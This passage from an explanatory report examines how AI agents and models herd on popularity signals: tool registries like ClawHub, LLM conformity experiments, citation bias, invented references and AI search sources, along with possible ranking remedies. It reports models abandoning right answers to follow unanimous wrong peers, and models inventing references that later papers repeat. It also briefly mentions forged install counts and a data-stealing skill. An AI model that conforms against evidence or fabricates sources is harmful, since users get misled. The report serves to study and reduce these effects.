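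| What the six peers said | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (three right, three wrong) | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |
| All gave the right answer | – | 51.5% |

Peers that unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while peers that unanimously gave the right answer raised the rate of helpful changes by only 19. If agents on a registry behaved this way, a false lead for A would do more damage than an equally large true lead for B could repair.

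The design partly explains the gap. The mixed group already favoured the right answer, by three votes to one for each wrong answer. Making everyone right increased that lead, while making everyone wrong reversed it. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The final figures, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the increases.

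The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed its peers, giving up 95.5% of its right answers when they were all wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were all right. Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored its peers, giving up 18.4% of its right answers and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones.

By van de Rijt's test, an average population of these models would start to recover from a unanimous error, because at most 62.9% of the agents that were initially right would repeat it. A population of Qwen agents would have very few dissenters to start the recovery. Agents that are initially wrong can also strengthen the error. Unanimous wrong peers led them to switch to the peers' answer in 56.8% of cases.

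Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers agreed on a wrong answer, but it also made the models less willing to accept correct answers. (The baseline differs from the table's 62.9% because it combines trials with and without labels such as "team leader" on one peer.) Asking models to reconsider their answers had a similar drawback. In a study of 23 models that Hashemi and colleagues cite, Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning reduced harmful changes and increased helpful ones when the model could work out the answer, but it didn't do both on two other sets of questions. An agent that can test a calendar skill may be closer to a model that can work out the answer, while an agent that can only read the skill's description has less to reason from.

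### Populations trapped against their own preference

Agents can get stuck on a choice even when they are free to change it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again, with no memory of its previous choice. The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few everyday choices such as tea or coffee.

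They found that one formula described nearly all the responses. Applied to our calendar skills, let m be the share of agents currently using A minus the share using B. The chance that the next agent chooses A is

½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias. If h is −0.1, agents behave as if A's lead were 0.1 smaller than it is.

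Suppose 40% of agents choose A when the two skills are equally popular, which makes β times h about −0.2. If β is 1.2, most agents end up using B, whatever A's starting share. If β is 2, there is a tipping point at about 60% of agents using A. Below that point, agents move towards B. Above it, A's share climbs to about 96% and stays there, even though every agent still mildly prefers B. With this strength of preference, A can keep its majority only if β is at least about 1.5.

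A's starting lead of 51% to 49% would be too small in either case. But when β is 2, someone could keep A in the lead permanently by using agents to push it above 60%, even if they later withdrew those agents.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by starting populations with 95% of agents on the opinion their model tended to reject. The formula correctly distinguished the populations that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60% of opinion pairs could trap a population of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

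The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one population of 50 ordinary agents, 35 of these stubborn agents permanently reversed the majority. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. On a question about energy, even 225 didn't permanently reverse the majority, and the population returned to its original view after they were removed.

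These agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no descriptions or evidence to assess, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where a model allowed it. Larger models followed the majority more closely, whereas in the song experiment the more capable models diverged less. The two results may be compatible, since the song agents had titles and lyrics to judge and some of their models could reason at length. But they show that greater capability alone doesn't guarantee independence.

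The populations also differ from a registry because an agent that switched removed its support from its old choice. On ClawHub, the old install stays in the count, so current users could have mostly recovered while the all-time count still favoured A.

### Predicting the tipping point from one agent

If agents' choices depend only on what they see, researchers can measure one agent's response and calculate what a whole population will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this in November with posts on a simulated social network. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, and asked whether it would too. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of numbers.

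An agent that declines to share a post decides again whenever another of its contacts shares it, so its overall chance of sharing grows even if each individual chance is small. Suppose its chance of sharing is 10% after one contact has shared, 20% after a second and 30% after a third. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, so the chance that it has shared by then is also about 50%.

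The researchers used these probabilities to predict cascades among 1,000 agents. Each cascade began with a few randomly chosen agents that had already shared the post. The post usually reached only a small part of the network until the number of starting agents passed a threshold, just above which it spread to most agents. They define the tipping point as the share of starting agents at which a cascade reaches at least half the network.

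The jump happens because each new sharer can prompt others. If each extra sharer leads to an average of 0.5 more, one extra sharer eventually results in two, counting itself. At an average of 0.9, it results in ten. As the average approaches one, the total grows without limit, so a tiny change in the number of starters can determine the outcome. In a network where a few agents had many contacts, the tipping point was between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents, depending on the post.

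The predictions closely matched simulations in which a language model made every decision, but only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used only an average response to the proportion of sharers often misplaced the tipping point, and no simple correction based on the network could fix them.

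The researchers have so far tested this method on one small model, mistral:7b, with one prompt and four political posts. They prompted the agent to maximise engagement, which an agent choosing a calendar skill has no reason to do. Measuring the responses took about two million queries per post, though the researchers could then predict new cascades without querying the model again.

The same approach could work for a registry. An experiment that varied only the install counts would supply the probabilities for simulating thousands of installs, but nobody has run one yet. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that the counts should vary in size as well as proportion. An agent that barely responds to a lead of 102 to 98 in a skill's first week might respond quite differently to a lead of 1,020 to 980, even though the leading skill has 51% of the installs in both cases.

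## What happens when AI systems choose which papers and sources to cite

Scientific citation was a popularity loop long before AI agents existed. A paper with many citations is easier to find and seems safer to cite, so it gets cited more. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named this version of the loop the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. Language models now suggest references to researchers, and AI search tools pick the sources their users see.

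### Price's rule for the next citation

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned this idea into a model in 1976. The chance that the next reference goes to a particular paper is

(its citations + 1) / (all citations so far + number of papers)

Without the 1 added to each paper's citation count, a new paper could never get its first citation. Suppose only two papers compare calendar tools. Paper A has 9 citations and paper B has 4, so A has a 10/15, or 67%, chance of getting the next one, whichever paper is better.

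This is the Pólya urn with new papers constantly added, which favours earlier papers. If all papers are equally good and each cites 30 others, a paper published when its field had 100 papers would have, on average, about 85 citations by the time the field has 10,000, compared with about 8 for a paper published when the field had 1,000.

Real citation counts are also very unequal, but that doesn't prove the rule, since better papers should get more citations anyway. Researchers can compare papers of the same age, from the same venue and with similar teams, though this never fully removes differences in quality. A cleaner method is to keep the paper the same and change one detail of how it is presented. Jiangen He did this with authors' names in *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), where models chose references from a list of real papers that had been given invented male or female author names. When the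 list had unequal numbers of male and female names, GPT-4o favoured the papers with male names, although the papers' content was the same. The same method would work for citation counts.

### What models cite from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the answers against three databases. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

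That comparison exaggerates the models' preference, because the papers humans cite also have far more citations than the field median. Suppose a field has 90 papers with 10 citations each and 10 papers with 900 each. The median paper has 10 citations, but the 10 most-cited papers receive 91% of all citations. Naser's prompts also asked for references that were either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", which steered the models towards famous work.

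A fairer baseline is what the same paper's human authors cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements without searching. Among the suggested papers that actually exist, the median citation count was 1,326 higher than among the original references. The gap remained after controlling for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. Results were similar for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

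In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for as many references as each paper contained. About 90% of the real papers it named were among the 10% most cited for their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the papers' own references.

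Only about 43% of GPT-4o's references matched a real publication, which could bias these figures. A model is more likely to get the details right for a paper it has seen many times, so removing the unmatched references leaves mostly famous papers. To check for this bias, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references from each paper's own list, and GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations.

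Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, looked at why authors cite. They took 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences, removed the sentences containing citations, and had six models write replacements and choose papers to cite. The models mostly chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose for the same purpose, and they favoured highly cited work most when supporting a claim. The gap was much smaller when they cited a paper to disagree with it or to describe a rival approach, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

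The models' citations were also less likely to contrast the cited work with the author's own or dispute it: 11% to 17% did so, compared with about 19% of the human citations. Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of the human sentences that contrasted or disputed a paper became supportive. When that happens, readers lose a warning that they can't get from the citation count.

### Visible counts or memory?

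*ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023), an early paper on environmental science, attributed the chatbot's choices to Google Scholar's citation counts. The experiments by Algaba and colleagues show that a model can favour highly cited papers without seeing citation counts or running a search. Highly cited papers also appear often in training data, so a model can reproduce the preference from memory alone.

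Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, tested the effect of visible citation counts by simulating a scientific community in which AI agents discussed ideas, searched for related papers and chose references for new papers. In the standard version, the search tool found relevant papers and showed each agent the 20 most cited, along with their citation counts. Three models produced networks in which a few papers received very many citations, although the pattern was weaker with GPT-3.5.

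The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Hiding citation information about papers and authors reduced concentration for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, but made no substantial difference for GPT-3.5. Showing agents 20 random relevant papers instead of the 20 most cited reduced concentration for all three models, and had a larger effect than hiding this information.

For two of the models, some of the preference came from visible citation counts. More of the concentration came from the search tool, much as list order mattered more than install counts in the calendar example. The simulation can't show how much came from memory, because even with the counts hidden, the agents saw only the most cited papers and could recognise them from their titles and abstracts. Each version also ran only three times per model.

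How well models remember a paper also depends on more than its citation count. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about 549 computer-science papers, such as who wrote them. The rank correlation between how well the models remembered a paper and its citations in May 2026 was 0.15. It was 0.19 for papers from 2024, most of which had no more than two citations when the models' training data ended. The models had probably seen some of these papers discussed or shared somewhere other than in citations. Both correlations are weak, and they don't show that the models' memory caused any of the later citations, because papers that attract early discussion may simply be better.

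### What changes in published papers

Researchers don't have to accept a model's suggestions, so the references in published papers could be quite different from those in experiments. The best evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before journal review) up to June 2024. It uses word patterns in abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, and compares the author's references before and after that point with those of similar authors who hadn't adopted one.

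Adopters then cited work that was 0.38 years younger and had 2.3% fewer citations, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books. A separate test used the February 2023 launch of Bing Chat, an AI search tool. People who reached the preprint site arXiv through Bing began opening newer and less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google.

Other evidence on age is mixed. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI and found that they favored recent work. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the researchers' own list of important papers, but the researchers had chosen those partly by citation count. In the 10,000-paper experiment, GPT-4o's references also looked more recent than the authors' own, but only because of the ones it invented. Its real references had the same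 median publication year.

| Study | Who chose the references | Citations, relative to the comparison | Age, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues, 166 papers | GPT-4, from memory | Median 1,326 higher | Older |
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | GPT-4o, from memory | More than twice as likely to be in the top 1% | Same median year |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models, from memory | Mostly 1.3 to 4.5 times as many | 1.6 to 3.3 years older when disagreeing or contrasting |
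| Tian and colleagues | ChatGPT and Claude, from memory | Lower than a list of important papers | More recent |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Authors who wrote with a model | 2.3% lower | 0.38 years younger |

Only the last row covers real authors, and its result runs counter to the Matthew effect. But someone who uses a model to polish an abstract may still choose every reference themselves. Authors who adopted AI may also have differed from other authors in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The data also end before AI tools that search the literature and compile long reports became common.

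An invented reference is a better sign that an author took references from a model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the preprint study, examined the real references in papers that also contained apparently invented ones. These real references tended to cite more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers without invented ones. This fits the laboratory results, but the papers with invented references also came from people with much less publishing experience than their peers, and newcomers might cite famous names even without a model.

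A longer reference list could also spread attention more widely. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with a model's help cite more references, on a wider range of topics, but warns that some of the additions may be only weakly relevant.

Experiments have measured models' preference for highly cited papers, and invented references in papers show that some people copy models' suggestions. Any effect on later citation counts is an inference from these two findings. The effect might be hard to detect. Suppose human authors give 30% of their references to the top 1% of papers, and a model gives 60%. If a tenth of all references came from the model and nobody removed any, the top 1% would receive 33%. Because citation practices change for many other reasons, a shift of three percentage points could easily go unnoticed for years. The feedback would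 also be slow because the citations have to be published first.

### Invented references that later papers repeat

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Some real references never match a database because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models became common. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site used mainly by social scientists.

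Journals removed few of the invented references. In biology preprints that the researchers followed to publication, 85.3% of them were still in the published version. The researchers also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but that other papers already cite.

This pattern looks like authors copying invented references from one another, but a shared model could also produce it. Churilov's models invented some of the same package names, so two authors could get the same false title from a model without reading each other's work. Naser's audit suggests that such overlap is fairly uncommon for references. In that audit, 16.5% of titles suggested by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those suggested by two.

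Invented references are also harder to catch when many papers repeat them. When a title was missing from the other databases, Zhao and colleagues accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. This use of a popularity signal is sensible for an obscure book, but an invented reference can also pass once enough papers cite it, so the total for 2025 may be too low.

Studies differ on how widespread invented references are. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many papers contain a few each. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 surveys of AI research and found 13 references that were probably invented, all in four papers. These findings are compatible, since even the worst of the four had only 7 among its 336 references, and 50 surveys are too few to settle the question.

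*GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them. Zhao and colleagues expect the same, but neither study traces a reference from a published paper into a later model's answers. The real references that appear alongside invented ones probably matter more for the Matthew effect, because there are far more of them and they add to the citation counts of real papers.

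### What AI search tools cite

AI search tools cite web pages in their answers, and they repeatedly cite familiar sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in ordinary Google results, in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and in answers from a GPT model with web search. Wikipedia also ranked first in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), but with only 3.6% of all citations.

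AI search may spread attention more widely than ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that traditional Google results contained a higher share of popular sites than either AI Overviews or Gemini, Google's chatbot. In *Answer Bubbles*, the GPT model's 100 most cited sites overlapped only 25% with Google's. But AI citations still partly follow existing rankings. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that, among sites appearing in both kinds of search, the AI tools most often cited the one that the traditional engine ranked first.

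The tools may also be most alike where independent opinions would be most useful. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared questions about popular and niche products and found that, for niche products, the AI tools relied on a concentrated set of shared sources instead of moving closer to Google's results. A small maker of calendar software might therefore depend on one or two review sites that several tools cite.

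Some citation preferences have little to do with popularity. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Wenxin, an AI search tool from the Chinese company Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to sites Baidu owned or was closely affiliated with. Those sites' share was 13.7 times what it was on other companies' tools. Doubao, from ByteDance, favoured ByteDance's sites almost as strongly. A company might do this deliberately, or its tool might have better access to the company's own pages.

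AI tools also cite text that AI wrote. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in which a detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower. The same review describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues of how Google's AI Overviews answer questions about subjects such as health and money. The Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for the pages' search rankings.

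Unlike a citation in a paper, a citation from an AI search tool doesn't add to a public count, and it brings few visitors. According to *User First Intelligence*, Chapekis and Lieb found in 2025 that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. A site could still gain if readers repeat the summary's claims and link to the source, or if later models learn from those pages. The audits of AI search record what the tools cite but don't track what happens to the cited sites afterwards.

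## Can the design of rankings weaken the loop?

A registry controls what agents see before they install anything, so it could weaken the loop without changing the agents. Companies that recommend films, songs and products have dealt with a similar loop for years. People choose partly from what the system suggests, and its later suggestions are based on those choices.

### When a recommender learns from its own suggestions

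Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 artificial users. Because they had created the users, they knew how much each one would enjoy every item, which a real company never knows. Each round had three steps:

1. Ten new items appear, and each user gets a ranked list that mixes them with the system's recommendations.
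2. Each user picks one item they haven't tried. The user's expected enjoyment counts, but so does position. The second item has to look 1.74 times as good as the first to win, and the tenth 6.3 times as good.
3. The system records the picks. In one version it learned from them once, after 50 rounds. In the other it learned again every round from the tenth onwards.

The researchers compared six recommenders, including one that ranked by popularity, one that ranked at random and an ideal one with access to everybody's true preferences. They measured sameness by the overlap between two users' histories. If two people have each picked ten items and share five, the overlap is 5 out of 15 distinct items, or 33%. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the useful comparison is with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

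When the system learned only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back. When it learned every round, all the recommenders except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and this excess similarity kept growing without making the picks more enjoyable. Ranking by popularity increased similarity the most across the whole population. Users who enjoyed their picks less tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

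These users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before picking it, so a recommender could add little information. An agent reading descriptions of two calendar skills knows much less about their value, so a good ranking could help it more.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each round they trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings, produced a list for every person, drew one film from each list and added it to that person's record with an estimated rating. Over 20 rounds, all three recommenders suggested increasingly popular films and covered less of the catalogue. The records of women, who made up 28% of the users, changed more than men's and moved towards the tastes of the mostly male population.

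The draw depended only on a film's place in the list, so a simulated user couldn't reject a film for being a poor match. The simulation therefore shows how far a ranking drifts without such rejections. Calendar skill B's chance of recovery depends on agents rejecting skills that are a poor match.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, included that resistance. In their model of two products, the recommender always suggests the one with more sales. A buyer accepts the suggestion with probability r and otherwise follows their own preference. If 40% of agents prefer A, its share of new installs is

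0.4 × (1 − r) + r when A leads, and 0.4 × (1 − r) when B leads

If half of the agents accept the suggestion (r = 0.5), A gets 70% when it leads, as in the earlier example, and 20% when B leads. If the two skills start level, A has a 38% chance of ending up permanently ahead. But if fewer than one agent in six accepts the suggestion, B always wins in the long run, and its share stays above its natural 60%.

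Fleder and Hosanagar also ran simulations with many products. A recommender could introduce each person to new products while steering everyone towards the same ones, so individual variety rose and overall variety fell. Giving less weight to the most popular products didn't always prevent this. But a recommender could increase variety if it replaced a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more. The same could be true for a registry that replaced its install leaderboard with a recommender.

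Recommenders built on language models seem to have the same weaknesses, although few studies follow them over many rounds. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Hou and colleagues, who found that language models favour popular items and items in certain list positions when they rank recommendations. In their own song experiment, sorting the songs by number of recommendations, instead of showing them in random order with their counts, raised average divergence from the songs' intrinsic appeal by 65%. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random didn't help. Popularity came up in every reasoning log from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

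### What researchers have tried

Few of the proposed remedies have been through a test with agents, and none of those tests took place on a live registry.

| Remedy | Main target | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hide counts | Herding | Tried with agents choosing songs |
| Delay counts | Herding | Modelled only |
| Shuffle the list | Herding | Tried with agents choosing songs and tools |
| Discount installs that came from a high position | Herding | Simulated with artificial users |
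| Reserve some choices for less popular tools | Herding | Modelled only |
| Tell agents to resist the crowd | Herding | Tried with 23 models answering questions |
| State limits in fixed fields, without sales text | Misleading descriptions | Tried with two small models |
| Use different models | Monoculture | Measured on questions, not in a loop |
| Scan skills independently | Monoculture and malware | In use on ClawHub, with a small accuracy check |
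| Count only verified use | Forgery | No published test found |
| Count agents and people separately | Forgery and herding | No published test found |
| Publish outcomes | Slow correction | Modelled only |

### Hiding counts and shuffling lists

Hiding the counts stops agents from copying them, and when they were hidden in the song experiment, separate groups of agents produced nearly identical rankings. But it also removes useful information. For example, agents can no longer screen out newly planted packages by requiring a low minimum number of installs. A registry could preserve that check by labelling both calendar skills "more than 100 installs" instead of showing exact counts. It would also have to stop sorting by installs.

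Delaying the display of install counts preserves the information in them but makes it available later. As noted earlier, if 100 agents whose own signals are right 60% of the time choose between two new skills before seeing any counts, the better skill ends up ahead about 97% of the time. If the next 900 agents install the leader, about 930 of the 1,000 get the better skill on average, compared with about 630 if all of them see earlier installs. Among the first 100 agents, about three fewer choose the better skill than would without the delay.

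However, this delay would last more than three months for a specialist skill with one install a day. It also doesn't address mistakes that the early agents share because they run on the same model.

Shuffling the list removes the lasting advantage of being listed first. Suppose half the agents install whatever comes first and the rest choose on merit. A gets 70 of every 100 installs when it is always on top, but only 45 when the order is shuffled. At that rate, B makes up its 40-install deficit after 400 more installs. The drawback is that once B is ahead, it still gets only 55 of every 100 installs, when a sorted list would give it 80. A registry could limit this drawback by shuffling only when two skills match the search equally well and neither has a clear record of better results.

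Shuffling also lets a registry measure the effect of position and correct its counts. If coming first doubles a skill's odds, A gets 57 of every 100 installs when it is listed first, although only 40 of every 100 agents would choose it on merit. Counting each of A's installs as half gives A 28.5 and B 43, which restores the 40–60 split. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting methods could make users less alike while also serving them better. To do this, a registry would need to record which list each agent saw as well as what it installed.

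### Changing what the listing says

As a remedy for misleading descriptions, Wang tested fixed fields that stated each tool's limits and contained no sales text. In the 40-attendee meeting task described earlier, which included praise for the tool that allowed too few attendees, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable calendar tool in 58% of trials with ordinary prose and 85% with fields. Across four tasks with numeric limits, the figure rose from 49% to 88%.

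Most of this gain came from weakening the praise. Nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials when it read prose descriptions without praise, compared with 75% when it saw fields beside a line of sales text. The fields also made nano less sensitive to list order, cutting the gap between the two positions from 71 points to 20. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields made no clear difference by themselves, but removing the sales text raised correct choices by 13 points.

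Warnings to the agent worked less reliably. In an exploratory test of five models, a system prompt saying that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label made the promoted tool less appealing to four of the five, though they usually still preferred it. Wang therefore holds registries responsible for fixing the problem. They could use fixed fields, keep sales text away from agents and shuffle the order of tools. Publishers have little reason to stop praising their tools, because each gains from praise whatever the others do.

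Nobody has tested Wang's three changes together in a registry. Somebody would also have to check the fields, since a dishonest publisher can enter a false figure such as "500 attendees" as easily as vague praise such as "world-class".

### Giving the less popular tool 5% of choices

A registry can also make sure that some agents keep trying the second-place tool, B. Suppose it assigns B to 5 of every 100 agents, while the other 95 behave as before and give A 70% of their installs. A's share of new installs falls to 0.95 × 70%, or 66.5%, so A still pulls further ahead. Reserving 5% would let B catch up and overtake A only if A were getting less than 52.6% of the other agents' installs. With A getting 70% of those installs, the registry would have to assign B to almost 29 of every 100 agents.

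The reserved choices are far more useful if the registry records their outcomes. In a full cascade, every agent installs A and nobody learns how well B works. Suppose A completes 80% of bookings and B completes 90%. If 50 of the next 1,000 agents get B and the rest get A, there is about a 98% chance that B will show the higher success rate. Switching everyone to B would then prevent 100 failed bookings in every 1,000. If B instead completed only 70%, the trial would cause about five extra failures.

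Those 50 agents might refuse, since each serves its own user better by installing whatever currently looks best. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, asked how a planner could persuade agents in this position. In their main model, each option has a fixed value that nobody knows until someone tries it. Each agent chooses once, in a known order, and only the planner sees the results.

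In one of their examples, option A's value could be anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and B's could be anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. A looks better, but B has a 30% chance of being better. The first agent tries A. If the planner publishes the result, the second agent tries B only if A's value was below zero, which happens one time in six, and otherwise everyone uses A forever.

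Now suppose the planner keeps the result private and recommends B to the second agent whenever A's value is below 1, which happens one time in three. An agent that gets this recommendation can infer that A's value is between −1 and 1. A's expected value is then zero, the same as B's, so the agent has no reason to refuse. If the third agent is recommended B, the second agent may have found B better, or the planner may still need someone to try it. The third agent can't tell which, but the chance that B has already proved better makes the recommendation worth following. The planner can therefore get the third agent to try B even for some values of A above 1.

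Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of agents who ever have to take such a risk is limited no matter how many arrive, so the average loss per agent shrinks towards zero as more arrive. Agents that don't know their place in the queue are even easier to persuade, because what is best for the average agent is then best for each of them. A visible install count would reveal their place. The navigation app Waze has used a version of this approach. Its president said it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it lacks information about that route.

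*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) studies how a recommender should introduce a new product. The best policy it finds recommends the product to some users more favourably than the evidence justifies. The policy does this rarely just after release, more often as time passes, and not at all once the evidence looks bad enough. It starts slowly because users have little reason to believe at first that the recommender knows anything. According to *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Microsoft's announcement of a talk by Hörner on this research, experimentation under the policy is faster than under full openness but slower than the ideal. Full openness may still be best if the recommender doesn't know how much each user gives up by trying the product, or if users decide when to ask for a recommendation.

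Both models assume a planner that acts in users' interests and sees how their choices turn out, whereas a registry mostly has data on installs. Neither research team tested its policy on AI agents. The models also leave out the risk of malicious skills. If an open registry reserves some choices for untried skills, skill C, which steals data, gets users without its publisher buying any stars. The registry would have to check new skills before sending users to them.

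### Telling agents to resist the crowd

A developer could instead tell agents to trust their own judgement. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the downside of such instructions. They had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after seeing the unanimous answer of several invented peers. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right.

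Each of the five methods that asked for an immediate answer improved either resistance or receptivity and worsened the other. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another method to avoid this tradeoff, telling models to decide on the merits and change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

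Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the crowd is right. Suppose an agent's own judgment is right 60% of the time, and the more popular tool is the better one 63% of the time, whether or not the agent is right. If Reflection had the same effects here, then per 100 choices it would stop the agent from abandoning 1.8 good ones, but also from correcting 3.9 bad ones. It would help only if the popular tool were better in fewer than about 44% of cases, as it might be on a registry full of forged counts. These effects were measured on exam questions, so the break-even point for real tools could be quite different.

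Step-by-step reasoning avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity only in subjects where models could often work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Hussain and Nielbo expect searches and tool calls to help more widely because these bring in evidence from outside the conversation, but have not tested this.

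A dissenting peer also helped only if it was right. With one correct peer among the wrong ones, models gave up 15.3% of their right answers for the wrong peers' answer, down from 22.8%. A dissenter with a different wrong answer made little difference. A registry might therefore gain nothing by showing a negative review of every popular skill simply for balance.

### Different models and independent scanners

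By the earlier estimates, using different models does little to reduce monoculture, because 1,000 agents from many model families provide only about one more independent opinion than 1,000 from a single family. Adding a weak model for variety also adds that model's mistakes.

Independent tests could add more if they are accurate. ClawHub already displays results from three scanners: one built on a language model, one that searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns, and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security products. Xiong and Zhang found that, of the 61,990 skills all three had judged, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

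Xiong and Zhang then had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a lower standard than calling it malicious.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% |
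| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Among skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers still found a concern in about 24%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. But they do show the problem with simple blocking rules. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would remove 39% of those that all three scanners had judged, many of them harmless, and would still let concerning ones through. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would remove less than 1%.

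Scanners also check skills for danger, not quality. B could pass all three and still double-book a meeting. A registry would therefore have to run the skills on real tasks to help agents choose, which takes more resources per skill.

### Counts that are harder to fake

To meet Spence's condition, a count should measure something that honest publishers get free and forgers have to buy. A registry could count a user only after a skill had completed real tasks for that user on several different days. B's publisher would pay nothing extra, because its users book meetings anyway. A forger would need accounts, computing time and days of waiting. If each false user cost $5 instead of $0.10, putting C ahead of A would cost about $5,100 instead of $102.

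That wouldn't stop a thief who expected to steal more. It would also require skills or agents to report on their use. Some users would refuse this for privacy reasons, so skills with privacy-conscious users would look less popular than they are. A skill needed only once a year, such as one for filing tax returns, could never show repeated use over a week.

Separate counts for agents and people would make the loop visible. Suppose agents chose A 900 times and people chose it 120 times, while agents chose B 400 times and people chose it 580 times. A would lead in total choices, 1,020 to 980, but a reader who suspected the agents of copying one another could look at the count from people instead. Separating the counts would take little extra work for platforms that already receive the agent's name, but the registry would still have to record who made each choice, and a forger can have an agent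 pose as a person.

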